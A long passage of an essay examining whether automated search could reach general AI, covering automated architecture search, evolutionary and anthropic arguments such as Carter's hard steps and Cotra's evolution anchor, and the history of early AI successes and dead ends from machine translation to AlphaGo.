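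Ideas may also get harder to find. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and co-authors estimated that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Suppose that researchers have used up the easier ideas by the time automation arrives, and only one method in 40,000 now works. With 1,000 trials a year, the expected wait is again 40 years. Automation still makes the search ten times as fast, since the wait at the old pace would now be 400 years, but the original 100-year wait has shrunk only to 40 years instead of ten. If trials also need four times as much computation, the expected wait is 160 years, longer than the original 100.

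Human work can be a limit too. If a trial takes eight days of programming and two days of human judgement, and agents do the programming ten times as fast, the trial still takes 2.8 days. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the constraint at Anthropic is now how fast people can review code. Running many trials at once doesn't help if the same people have to review them all.

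All of this assumes that trials are random. Agents that learn from each result could do better than the tenfold gain, because they would also raise the chance that the next trial succeeds. They could do worse if those results are misleading.

### A wider search or a faster one

Researchers disagree about whether automation will widen the search or only speed up work on approaches they have already chosen. Those who expect it to widen the search argue that when trials take little time and effort, it becomes worthwhile to test ideas that no person would spend months on. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, describes one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs as counterintuitive, yet Google used it in its next generation of AI chips. Clune makes a similar case for searches that pursue many different tasks at once, since most of the tasks can lead nowhere as long as some produce useful results.

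ASI-Arch gives more support to the other view. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify where the ideas in each design came from. Across all designs, 51.7% of the ideas came from human papers, 38.2% came from the system's own earlier experiments, and 10.1% were original. Among the 105 best designs, only 6.6% were original. These designs mostly used standard components, and rarely the more exotic ones that other candidates tried. Xu and colleagues consider this sensible in a specialised field. It is sensible if the goal is a slightly better DeltaNet, but less so if AGI needs a component nobody has thought of.

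The safeguards in such a search can also narrow it. ASI-Arch discards any design whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because such a large improvement probably means that the design leaks the answers to the model. It also stops any run that trains at less than half of DeltaNet's speed. Both rules avoid a lot of wasted computation, but they would eliminate a real breakthrough that lowered the loss too much or trained too slowly at first. A search that starts with models of 20 million parameters could also undervalue a design whose advantage grows with scale, as the Transformer's seems to have done.

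The narrowness isn't inherent in automation, because people could relax these rules or tell the agents to explore less familiar ideas. But someone would then have to decide which unfamiliar ideas deserve a larger trial. According to gentic.news, a news aggregator, Anthropic said in June that people were still better at recognising when an approach is a dead end. It also reports that when Anthropic compared how its best model and humans chose the next step in research sessions, the model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If that comparison is fair, the models are improving at choosing the next step, but that is easier than recognising that the whole approach won't work.

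## What the evolution of intelligence implies

Natural selection is the one search we know of that found general intelligence. It kept whichever random changes helped animals to reproduce, and eventually it produced people. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued from this that people can probably build human-level AI before long. Moravec compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

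Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the argument that evolution shows human-level AI is achievable. They define human-level AI as systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains, regardless of cost. In the first version, evolution's success shows that the problem can't be extremely difficult, so engineers will solve it with their own methods. In the second, engineers repeat evolution's search by running an evolutionary algorithm on fast enough computers.

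Both versions assume that evolution did not need extraordinary luck. The first also assumes that engineers can do what evolution did, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that this needs separate support. The comparison with flight gives only partial support. Aeroplanes fly faster than any bird, but nobody has built a machine that feeds itself, heals and reproduces as a mosquito does.

Evolution also supports Gyges's point that a large search space is not an obstacle by itself. Shulman and Bostrom cite a rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each with four options, which allows about 10^(1.8 billion) sequences. Evolution tried almost none of them. It has no foresight, but it builds on genomes that already work instead of picking sequences at random.

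### Every observer comes from a success

Shulman and Bostrom's main objection is that our own existence is biased evidence. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve will live on a planet where it did. We therefore can't tell which case we are in from the fact that it evolved on Earth.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people, in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

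Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more people in them, so before looking at your room number, you think tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this out, and the two become equally likely.

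The self-indication assumption strongly favors the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily. If intelligence evolves easily, there are about 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it didn't, so the assumption multiplies the odds of this hypothesis by 10^1000. Hardly any biological evidence could outweigh that. The same reasoning makes us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, provided we gave that any chance to begin with. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to distrust the assumption when it is applied to the evolution of intelligence too.

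If we apply the self-sampling assumption and treat ourselves as drawn from all intelligent observers, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily. Useful evidence then comes from things that could have gone differently without preventing our existence.

### Abilities that evolved once or many times

Intelligence also appeared in animals that are not our ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and one bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, which separated about 100 million years ago, also use tools. Observers would exist even if all these animals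 were stupid, so Shulman and Bostrom count their abilities as evidence that evolution can get from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal without much luck.

Many other abilities have evolved repeatedly. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times. Wolves and dogs follow another animal's gaze, as do monkeys and apes. Learning to imitate sounds, which is part of what language requires, evolved separately in songbirds, parrots, bats and whales.

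*A multi-trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* compares 35 traits of body, brain and behaviour across the animal kingdom. It finds that the lineages with complex cognition each went through several transitions in which many traits changed, and identifies sharp eyes and layered visual regions of the brain as especially important. If so, complex cognition needs many parts together, as Clune and Goertzel would expect, but the combination has evolved more than once.

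There are several possible objections to this evidence. Animals may behave alike for different reasons, and Barton and Barrett (2025) ask in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* whether simple, low-level explanations are enough. An octopus's brain might also be good at what octopuses do but impossible to extend, like a chess program. All these lineages also inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and perhaps something less obvious that made later intelligence possible. Every eye, for example, depends on opsins, light-sensitive proteins already present in the common ancestor of all animals with eyes. Shulman, in slides on the same subject, concludes that either human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily, there is a hard step between crows or chimpanzees and humans, or the common ancestor had an unusually extensible kind of brain.

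The abilities that seem to matter most for building a civilisation have appeared only once, as far as anyone knows. They include language with a full grammar and cumulative culture on the human scale, in which each generation improves on what it learnt from the last until people have knowledge that nobody could have worked out alone. These abilities look extremely improbable if judged by a simple base rate of one success among millions of animal species.

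The single known case of human-level intelligence evolving is compatible with almost any probability of its doing so. Observers who ask how likely it was must have at least one case in their past, so they can't count zero. The first species to succeed may also prevent a second from appearing. Suppose that apes typically need 20 million years to evolve human-level intelligence, and that the first species to do so takes over the planet within 100,000 years. Observers would then usually find just one such species, as they would if the typical wait were 20 trillion years. Humans may have helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction, so we may have removed a second case ourselves.

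Mills and colleagues add that evidence of earlier cases can disappear. Biologists long believed that complex cells had acquired photosynthetic structures directly from bacteria only once, over a billion years ago. Then they found that the amoeba *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, palaeontologists could not have recognised what they were.

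Human abilities also have precursors in other animals, and Mills and colleagues quote a review that found no higher cognitive ability in humans that lacked them. This makes a smooth path from apes to humans more plausible but doesn't prove there was one, since a small difference in each ability could still require an unlikely change in the brain.

### Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 from the timing of human evolution that intelligence is rare. Life on Earth will probably last for about another billion years before the brightening Sun ends it, so humans appeared after roughly 80% of the available time. The time that intelligence typically takes to evolve depends on biology, while the Sun's lifetime depends on physics, so there is no reason to expect them to be similar. If intelligence typically took much less time than the Sun allows, humans should have appeared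 early. If it typically takes far longer, it will usually never appear, but the rare successes will tend to come late, as humans did.

He explained the rarity by a few essential steps that are "hard", which *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) defines as unlikely to happen within the time allowed. Suppose there are two hard steps, which have to happen in order, and each has a tiny constant chance of happening per year. Every pair of years, one for the first step and a later one for the second, is then practically equally likely. On the few planets where both steps happen in time, their dates are therefore distributed like two points picked at random on a timeline. Two such points divide the line into three pieces with equal average lengths.

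In general, if *n* hard steps all occur within a window of length *T*, they divide it into *n* + 1 gaps with an average length of

*T* / (*n* + 1).

Suppose five hard steps must occur within a window of six billion years. On planets where all five succeed, the average gap between steps is one billion years, and the last step comes after five billion years on average, leaving one billion. This is roughly the situation on Earth. These averages don't depend on the chance of each step, so a step that would typically take 10 billion years and one that would take 10^100 years look the same on those planets.

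The economist Robin Hanson compares this to picking locks, in an example that Shulman and Bostrom quote. Someone has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear about it only if all five open in time. The expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In successful attempts, the two easy locks take about as long as expected, but the three hard ones all take roughly the same time, a fraction of an hour. If the hardest lock took a million years on average instead, its time in successful attempts would hardly change. Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) argues that, because of the same effect, life's early appearance on Earth doesn't show that life starts easily.

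Under this model, our position in the window still makes a very long series of hard steps unlikely. Among planets where all *n* steps occur in time, the share that finish within the first 80% of the window is 0.8^*n*, which is 21% for seven steps but about one in 5 billion for a hundred. Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last was the origin of humans, the other four would be scattered over the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell in those 6 million years is about 0.5%.

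This is good news for engineers only up to a point, because one hard step can be as hard as many combined. The model also misses some dead ends. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but usually in a form that can't develop into human-level intelligence, and that whichever form comes first takes all the available niches. Intelligence would then be very rare, although the timing on successful planets would look ordinary. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall) extends the model to include disasters that undo a step. Planets that succeed under those conditions tend to have passed through the vulnerable stages quickly, so there could be more hard steps than the gaps between them suggest.

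### Whether there were any hard steps

The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals, and humans. Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion. The average fits Carter's model well, but the gaps are too regular, since the model predicts a standard deviation of about 0.85 billion years for five steps in six billion years. Researchers also look for candidates that are well spaced, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems.

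Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps. Earth scientists can think of several reasons why intelligence would have been delayed even if it was easy to evolve, though Carter could think of none. The published version of the paper, *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2025), concentrates on oxygen. The highest places where people live permanently suggest that humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere did not reliably reach that level until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history so far. On this account, humans came late because the planet took a long time to become habitable for them, and the candidate hard steps look unique because the first successes excluded later ones or because traces of others are lost.

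Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative also requires the environmental changes to have been likely. If oxygen accumulated only by luck, intelligence would still be improbable, but for geological rather than biological reasons. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, accepts that there were long delays and adds them to the model. If steps are followed by delays, totalling *D*, during which the next step can't happen, the expected date of the last step becomes (*nT* + *D*) / (*n* + 1). Watson (2008) had estimated about four hard steps. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the best fit falls to two or three.

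Astronomers may eventually be able to test this by looking for oxygen-rich atmospheres made by life on other planets. These should be very rare if oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, but common on old planets like Earth if there were no hard steps.

Most of this dispute matters little for AGI. Engineers already have computers and electricity, so it doesn't matter to them how unlikely complex cells or a breathable atmosphere were. They need to know whether the evolution of brains included a hard step. Watson thinks the origin of humans probably was one, since there seems to be no fundamental reason why a species with technology couldn't have evolved at any time in the last 500 million years. But evolution was not selecting for technology, and an ability can be rare in nature because its benefits seldom outweigh the energy a large brain uses. Anyone selecting directly for intelligence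 would not face that kind of difficulty.

### The cost of repeating the search

If evolution did not need much luck, one can estimate how much computation repeating it would take. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate in 2020 as part of a forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary, her framework treats computation as a key bottleneck to progress. It estimates the computation required in six ways. One of these, the "evolution anchor", assumes that training transformative AI would take about as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons.

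Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes the calculation:

1. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
2. The typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10^4 operations per second.
3. About 10^21 such animals were alive at any time, so together they performed 10^25 operations per second.
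4. Multiplying by the number of seconds gives 10^41 operations.

The arithmetic is right to the nearest power of ten. Unrounded, 600 million years is 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, and the total is about 2 × 10^41. The inputs are much less certain. Shulman and Bostrom started from insects and assumed 10^25 neurons in all. They estimated that a simulation finishing in a year would need 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, or about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations in total, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. Their low estimate looks too low, because even at one operation per second for each neuron, simulating a billion years would take 3 × 10^41 operations.

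In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to check the figure using the energy that Earth receives from the Sun. They calculated upper bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 from the efficiency of the human body and of the human brain. These are hard to accept as firm limits, because if the brain performs 10^15 operations per second on 20 watts, all the sunlight of the last 600 million years could power about 10^47 operations. The bounds must therefore count only a tiny part of that energy.

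Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4, released in 2025. That training run was among the largest with a public estimate, but the evolution anchor is 200 trillion times as large. If training runs grew fourfold every year, they would take about 24 years to close the gap, and the first hundredfold increase would take over three of those years. Cotra gave the anchor only 10% of the weight in her forecast, and allowed for the requirement to fall over time as algorithms improved.

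Sempere objects that the anchor leaves out the environment. A program that learns Go has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network, and a simulated animal needs a world to live in. He estimates that the game *Minecraft* needs about 5 × 10^11 operations per second. If every simulated nematode had a world of that complexity to itself, the total would rise by a factor of 50 million, to about 5 × 10^48. Many animals could share one world, which would take much less computation, but a world as detailed as Earth could take far more. In the forum discussion of *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, a commenter noted that Cotra had considered this and thought, without great confidence, that the model would probably take more computation than its environment.

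The selection effect could raise the computation required much further. If intelligence evolves on one planet in a million, someone who repeats the search should expect to simulate about a million planets.

However, most of evolution's effort did not go toward intelligence. It selected for resistance to parasites and for fast growth, kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and could not detect when it was stuck at a local optimum. Engineers could avoid much of this with an artificial environment that rewards reasoning directly and gets harder in small steps. Shulman and Bostrom say nobody knows whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A reduction of 15 would bring 10^41 down to 10^26, within reach of Grok 4's training compute, while a reduction of 5 would still leave more than a billion times what Grok 4 used. But the designers must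 choose a score for the search to maximize, and the maze experiments show how a reasonable-looking score can make a search worse.

Engineers can also skip the search for a brain and train one promising design. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* contrasts the evolution anchor with another of Cotra's, based on a single human lifetime. The lifetime anchor assumes that most of the computation goes into learning, whereas the evolution anchor assumes that most goes into finding a structure that can learn. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^24 in 30 years. Language models also benefit from text written by people with evolved brains, so they don't have to rediscover everything those people knew. Yet Grok 4's training used about 500 times the lifetime figure without producing AGI. Either its learning algorithm needs far more computation than a child's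 brain does, or evolution gave that brain something that training on text has not replaced.

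## Early successes and dead ends in the history of AI

People have been searching for machine intelligence since the 1950s, with far fewer trials than evolution had. Many early programs did something impressive, but then progress stalled. Sceptics treat this history as evidence for the guidance premise, because so many near-successes did not lead to general intelligence. But experts also dismissed some methods that later worked.

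### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel worked on machine translation in the 1950s and became one of its best-known critics. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, quotes a talk in which Bar-Hillel warned AI researchers against the common mistake of assuming that only technical work remains once a computer has done something for the first time. He thought the step from not doing a task at all to doing it a little is much smaller than the step from there to doing it well.

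The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy and thought Bar-Hillel had been too generous. Bar-Hillel had said that the remaining distance may be longer than it looks, and Dreyfus added that the direction may be wrong. He argued that a result counts as a first step only if there is reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal.

One of Dreyfus's examples is STUDENT, a program by Daniel Bobrow that solved algebra problems stated in English. It turned sentences into equations, using equality and five arithmetic operations, and recognised a quantity only if the problem always used the same phrase for it. A user could teach it that distance equals speed times time, but it could not use the formula twice in one problem. Bobrow said that STUDENT "understood" English only in a narrow sense, yet he also called it a first step towards conversation with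 computers. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote that STUDENT understands English, without the quotation marks. Dreyfus noted that five years later nobody had produced the more sophisticated version that Bobrow expected.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who said that calling such programs progress was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The monkey does get a few metres closer, but its distance from the Moon would be as misleading a score as the robot's distance from the goal in the maze experiments.

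Mitchell lists four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts, and the first is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She points out that people hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps toward general intelligence. Nobody extended Deep Blue into anything more general, but researchers did extend GPT-3's method, and conversational programs, which Mitchell said had proved harder to build than expected, are now everyday products. A reader in 2021 could not have told from the announcements alone which of the three systems would lead to further progress.

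The roboticist Rodney Brooks makes a less dismissive comparison in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, where he likens deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, to the first powered aeroplanes. He expects it to change daily life as much as aeroplanes did, but he compares reaching human-level intelligence to reaching the Moon, which no improved aeroplane could do. Somebody would first have to invent the equivalent of a rocket. Brooks says he held this belief before he found the analogy, so the analogy illustrates the belief but doesn't support it. A reader of his post objected that only empty space lies between aeroplanes and the Moon, whereas many useful partial minds may lie between present AI and human-level AI, and some of them could become parts of the rocket.

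### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, wrote a long and angry reply to Dreyfus's earlier papers, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He argued that the failure of one method does not show that a problem is unsolvable. For example, when Dreyfus claimed that computers would take too long to search very long lists, Papert answered that nobody looks up a telephone number by reading the directory from the first page.

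Papert also accused Dreyfus of ignoring quantities. A program that fails on a small computer might succeed on one with a thousand or a million times the capacity. Papert distinguished four barriers to building an intelligent robot: things no finite machine can do, gaps in current theory, lack of money, and lack of talented people. He argued that Dreyfus took the failures of small, cheap experiments as signs of the first barrier, when a lack of money or talented people could explain them.

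The apparent stagnation of AI research could also have been a sign of maturity. Early aviation pioneers built and flew whole aeroplanes, while later engineers worked on metals or airflow and could not have built an aeroplane alone. Someone who judged both groups by whether they had flown would have concluded that aviation was in decline. The argument is fair, but it could excuse any lack of results. It is informative only if it specifies which technical problems stand in the way and what a program could do once researchers had solved them.

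Papert's favourite argument against Dreyfus was about chess. Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess", and then lost to an MIT program while another of his papers was in press. The loss showed that he was a poor judge of how far chess programs could go, but not that they were a step towards general intelligence, and they turned out not to be much of one.

The first-step fallacy is to expect a method to reach its goal because it had early success, and it is likewise a mistake to rule a method out after a few years without progress. A review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books made a similar criticism, saying that old boasts and disappointments were becoming less relevant to AI's prospects. According to the review, the real disagreement was over whether moving from simple problems to complex ones takes only more of the same. Individual cases can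 help answer that question because they show what happened when people tried to make that move.

### Machine translation

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed journalists a computer that translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. It had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar, and its makers had chosen sentences that fit these limits. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, said that machine translation in important fields might be a reality in five years, perhaps three. Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote in *The Future of Machine Translation* that interest in using computers for such tasks began when they proved extremely good at long calculations, which people had thought required human intelligence.

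Yngve (1964), who worked on translation himself, recalls that simple rules for rearranging words first made word-for-word translations considerably better, though still far from satisfactory. Researchers then had their programs work out the grammar of each sentence, which settled some ambiguities but not others. In Bar-Hillel's most famous example, which Asia Times (2020) repeats, a boy is looking for his toy box, and the story ends with "The box was in the pen." The pen must be a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A program can't determine this from grammar, or reliably from a rule that looks for the word "toy" nearby, since a story can easily mention both kinds of pen.

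Bar-Hillel concluded in 1960 that no existing or imaginable program could get this right. He thought researchers had misled themselves and their sponsors into waiting for full automation when they already knew how to build a useful system that left part of the work to people. He had been cautious early on; a report in Time's *Science* section describes him as giving up on literature and aiming only at technical prose.

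In 1966, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, known as ALPAC, reported that machine translation was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. It found recent machine translations of ordinary scientific text less readable than samples from a 1954 demonstration. The demonstration had used carefully chosen sentences that were easy to translate, which made ten years of progress look like a decline. American funding for machine translation largely ended soon afterward.

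A different method revived machine translation. In the late 1980s, instead of writing rules, IBM researchers used the bilingual records of the Canadian Parliament to estimate which French phrases tend to correspond to which English ones. Neural networks replaced these statistical systems in the 2010s, and in 2017 a Google team working on translation designed the Transformer. Language models based on it normally interpret the word "pen" in Bar-Hillel's example correctly, although nobody gave them a list of facts about the sizes of pens and boxes. Bar-Hillel was right that the programs of his day could not be patched until they worked, but he was wrong to think that nobody would ever imagine a program that did.

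### The General Problem Solver and the combinatorial explosion

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw began work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. It used a method that they believed people use too:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference.
2. Choose an action that reduces differences of that kind.
3. If the action is not yet possible, make it a subgoal to bring about the conditions for it, and start again from step 1.

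The General Problem Solver (GPS) solved logic exercises and puzzles by setting subgoals. To move a sofa into the next room, for instance, one has to carry it, and if it does not fit through the door, taking off its legs becomes a subgoal. In 1960, Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years (quoted in Mitchell).

But the method was general only once a person had described the problem in the right form, with a list of relevant differences and the actions that reduce them. Finding that description is often the hard part. Thomas Evans, who wrote a program for analogy puzzles, also pointed out that GPS worked on each subgoal without information about how it served the larger plan, so it wasted much of its time on subgoals that led nowhere. By the time Dreyfus published his book, Newell had abandoned GPS.

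GPS and programs like it also ran into the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets longer. If each position in a game allows *b* moves, there are *b*^*n* ways to play the next *n* moves, counting both players' moves. Papert used 7 as a plausible average for draughts and 30 for chess. With those averages, there are about 118,000 possible sequences of six moves in draughts and 729 million in chess. A computer a million times as fast could look only about four moves further ahead in chess.

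The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains a survey of AI that Britain's main research funder requested from James Lighthill, a mathematician with no background in the field. He spent two months on it. He saw respectable progress in some applied work, such as reading printed characters, but called progress in speech recognition and machine translation very disappointing. He mainly argued that methods that work on small problems fail on realistic ones because of the combinatorial explosion. The funder and much of the British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade.

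John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic is by definition a device for reducing it. He admitted that some people had briefly expected too much of general heuristics. He also criticised the inventors of general schemes such as GPS for believing that any problem would fit into them and publishing predictions on that basis. Yet he thought that one such scheme would most likely prove adequate eventually.

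Chess shows how much a heuristic can reduce a search. Looking 12 moves ahead means considering 30^12 sequences, or about 5 × 10^17. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second, and at that speed the search would take 84 years. However, a program can stop examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative. If it happens to examine the best moves first, it reaches the same decision after looking at only about 1.5 billion positions, which takes about seven seconds.

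McCarthy had expected that programs would have to recognise patterns and "chess ideas", as well as search better, to play chess at master level. But the chess computer Belle reached that level in 1983 mainly by searching very fast. McCarthy had therefore overestimated how much insight a program would need to get around the combinatorial explosion, whose severity the critic had also overestimated.

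### SHRDLU and other small worlds

In the 1960s researchers at MIT and elsewhere gave programs detailed knowledge of small subjects. Evans's program solved the analogy puzzles used in intelligence tests about as well as an average tenth-grader. Evans sketched a more general version, but Dreyfus found no publication on it in the following years. Ross Quillian tried to store the meanings of words as a network of connected facts. He had definitions for 50 to 60 words, and reported that 850 would need more memory than computers of the time had. Dreyfus asked whether the network grew in proportion to the number of words or exponentially, but found no answer.

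The most impressive program of this type was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd completed at MIT around 1970. A person typed English sentences to a simulated robot that moved coloured blocks and pyramids. SHRDLU could pick up a big red block when told to, work out what "it" referred to, ask for clarification when an order could refer to either of two pyramids, and explain why it had made an earlier move. Many researchers hoped to extend this success to larger worlds by adding more knowledge.

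Winograd's program SHRDLU succeeded because its world was simple. Winograd could list every kind of object, every property that mattered and every action, and could define the words in those terms. Nobody has done this for a kitchen, where a pan may be hot, dirty, borrowed or too heavy for a child. Each new fact can also affect how the program should use the old ones. Winograd came to doubt that the approach could lead to real understanding of language, and turned to designing computers for people to use.

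Researchers continued to use one of Terry Winograd's example sentences long after his program SHRDLU. The sentence says that a city council refused some demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. "They" refers to the council, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators. In 2012 Hector Levesque and co-authors proposed a test built from such pairs, expecting that a program would need common-sense reasoning to pass. By 2019, language models were getting about 90% of one standard set right, and researchers then argued about whether the models had common sense or the test had been too easy.

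### Expert systems

Expert systems avoided the problem of general knowledge because each covered only one profession. Researchers interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. One such system, MYCIN, recommended treatments for serious infections. In a 1979 evaluation with ten cases of meningitis, specialists who did not know the source of each recommendation judged 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five members of Stanford's medical faculty. The computer maker Digital Equipment used another system, XCON, to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and estimated that XCON saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year.

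This led governments to expect much more. Mitchell describes Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was meant to produce a new kind of computer with ambitious AI at its core, and the American programme launched in response. Companies built special computers for running AI software. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott warned that all this could end in a collapse of funding, an "AI winter", and roughly five years later it did.

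The systems were brittle. They did well on cases that the rules covered but could fail absurdly on others, because specialists rely on much everyday knowledge that they do not think to mention. McCarthy pointed out in 1984 that MYCIN would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic for cholera and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but without fluids the patient would probably die long before that. The rules were also laborious to maintain, since engineers had to check each change against thousands of existing rules.

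Expert systems succeeded as products, and software for tax returns and insurance claims still works in much the same way. They were a dead end only as a route to general intelligence. This distinction matters when listing failures, because a method can meet all its customers' goals and still disappoint people who wanted something else from it.

### Neural networks

In 1958 the US Navy demonstrated the perceptron, a simple neural network designed by Frank Rosenblatt. It learnt to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

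A basic perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* proved limits on what such a network can compute. The best-known example is "exclusive or", which is yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose the weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the threshold is *t*. The total is 0 when both inputs are off, and the answer must be no, so *t* cannot be negative. The answer must be yes when only one input is on, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*. Their sum then also exceeds *t*, so the network wrongly answers yes when both inputs are on.

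A network with an extra layer can easily detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and a third turns on only when the first unit is on and the second is off. But nobody had a good general way to train such networks, and Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to more layers to be sterile.

Papert made much the same mistake he had found in Dreyfus. In his memo criticising Dreyfus, he had insisted that the failure of one method proves little and that a million times more computing power could change everything. He also called Dreyfus an extremist, along with people at the opposite extreme who hoped for intelligence from randomly connected or self-organising machines.

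Dreyfus quotes a 1966 survey in which Ray Solomonoff called simulated evolution "incomparably more promising" than simulated neural networks, on the grounds that people knew almost nothing useful about real ones. Most funding went to programs that manipulated symbols. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later wrote that the symbolic and neural network schools came from different traditions, the first using logic and the second statistics.

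Interest in neural networks revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to work out how each weight in a layered network contributes to its errors. Networks of the 1980s and 1990s could read handwritten digits but did not scale to harder problems, and interest faded again. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a large network in a contest to recognise ImageNet photographs. They had trained it on 1.2 million photographs, using two graphics cards made for video games. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

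Backpropagation was decades old by the time neural networks became widely successful. The main changes were more data, faster chips and some details of training. Someone who called neural networks a dead end in 1975 or 2000 would have had good evidence but would have been wrong, since nearly all of today's leading AI systems are built on them.

### Computer Go

After Deep Blue's success, the board game Go looked like the best case for a permanent barrier. A position typically allows about 250 moves, so there are over 300,000 times as many ways to play the next six moves as in chess. Writing a formula for who is ahead is also much harder than in chess. McCarthy had said that a successful Go program would certainly need to divide a position into subproblems and combine the answers. In 1997 the *New York Times* quoted a scientist and Go enthusiast who thought it might take a computer a hundred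 years to beat people.

The first large advance in computer Go came in 2006, when a program judged positions by playing many partly random games from them to the end and counting the wins, instead of using a formula. It then spent more of its time on the moves that had done well. This method made programs as good as strong amateurs, but in 2014 they still needed a head start of several stones against professionals.

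DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks that suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. The next year, a version that had learnt only by playing against itself beat the original. Faster hardware alone would not have solved the problem, because a program that searches every move could look little more than one move further ahead on a computer a thousand times as fast. The networks mattered because they focused the search on promising moves.

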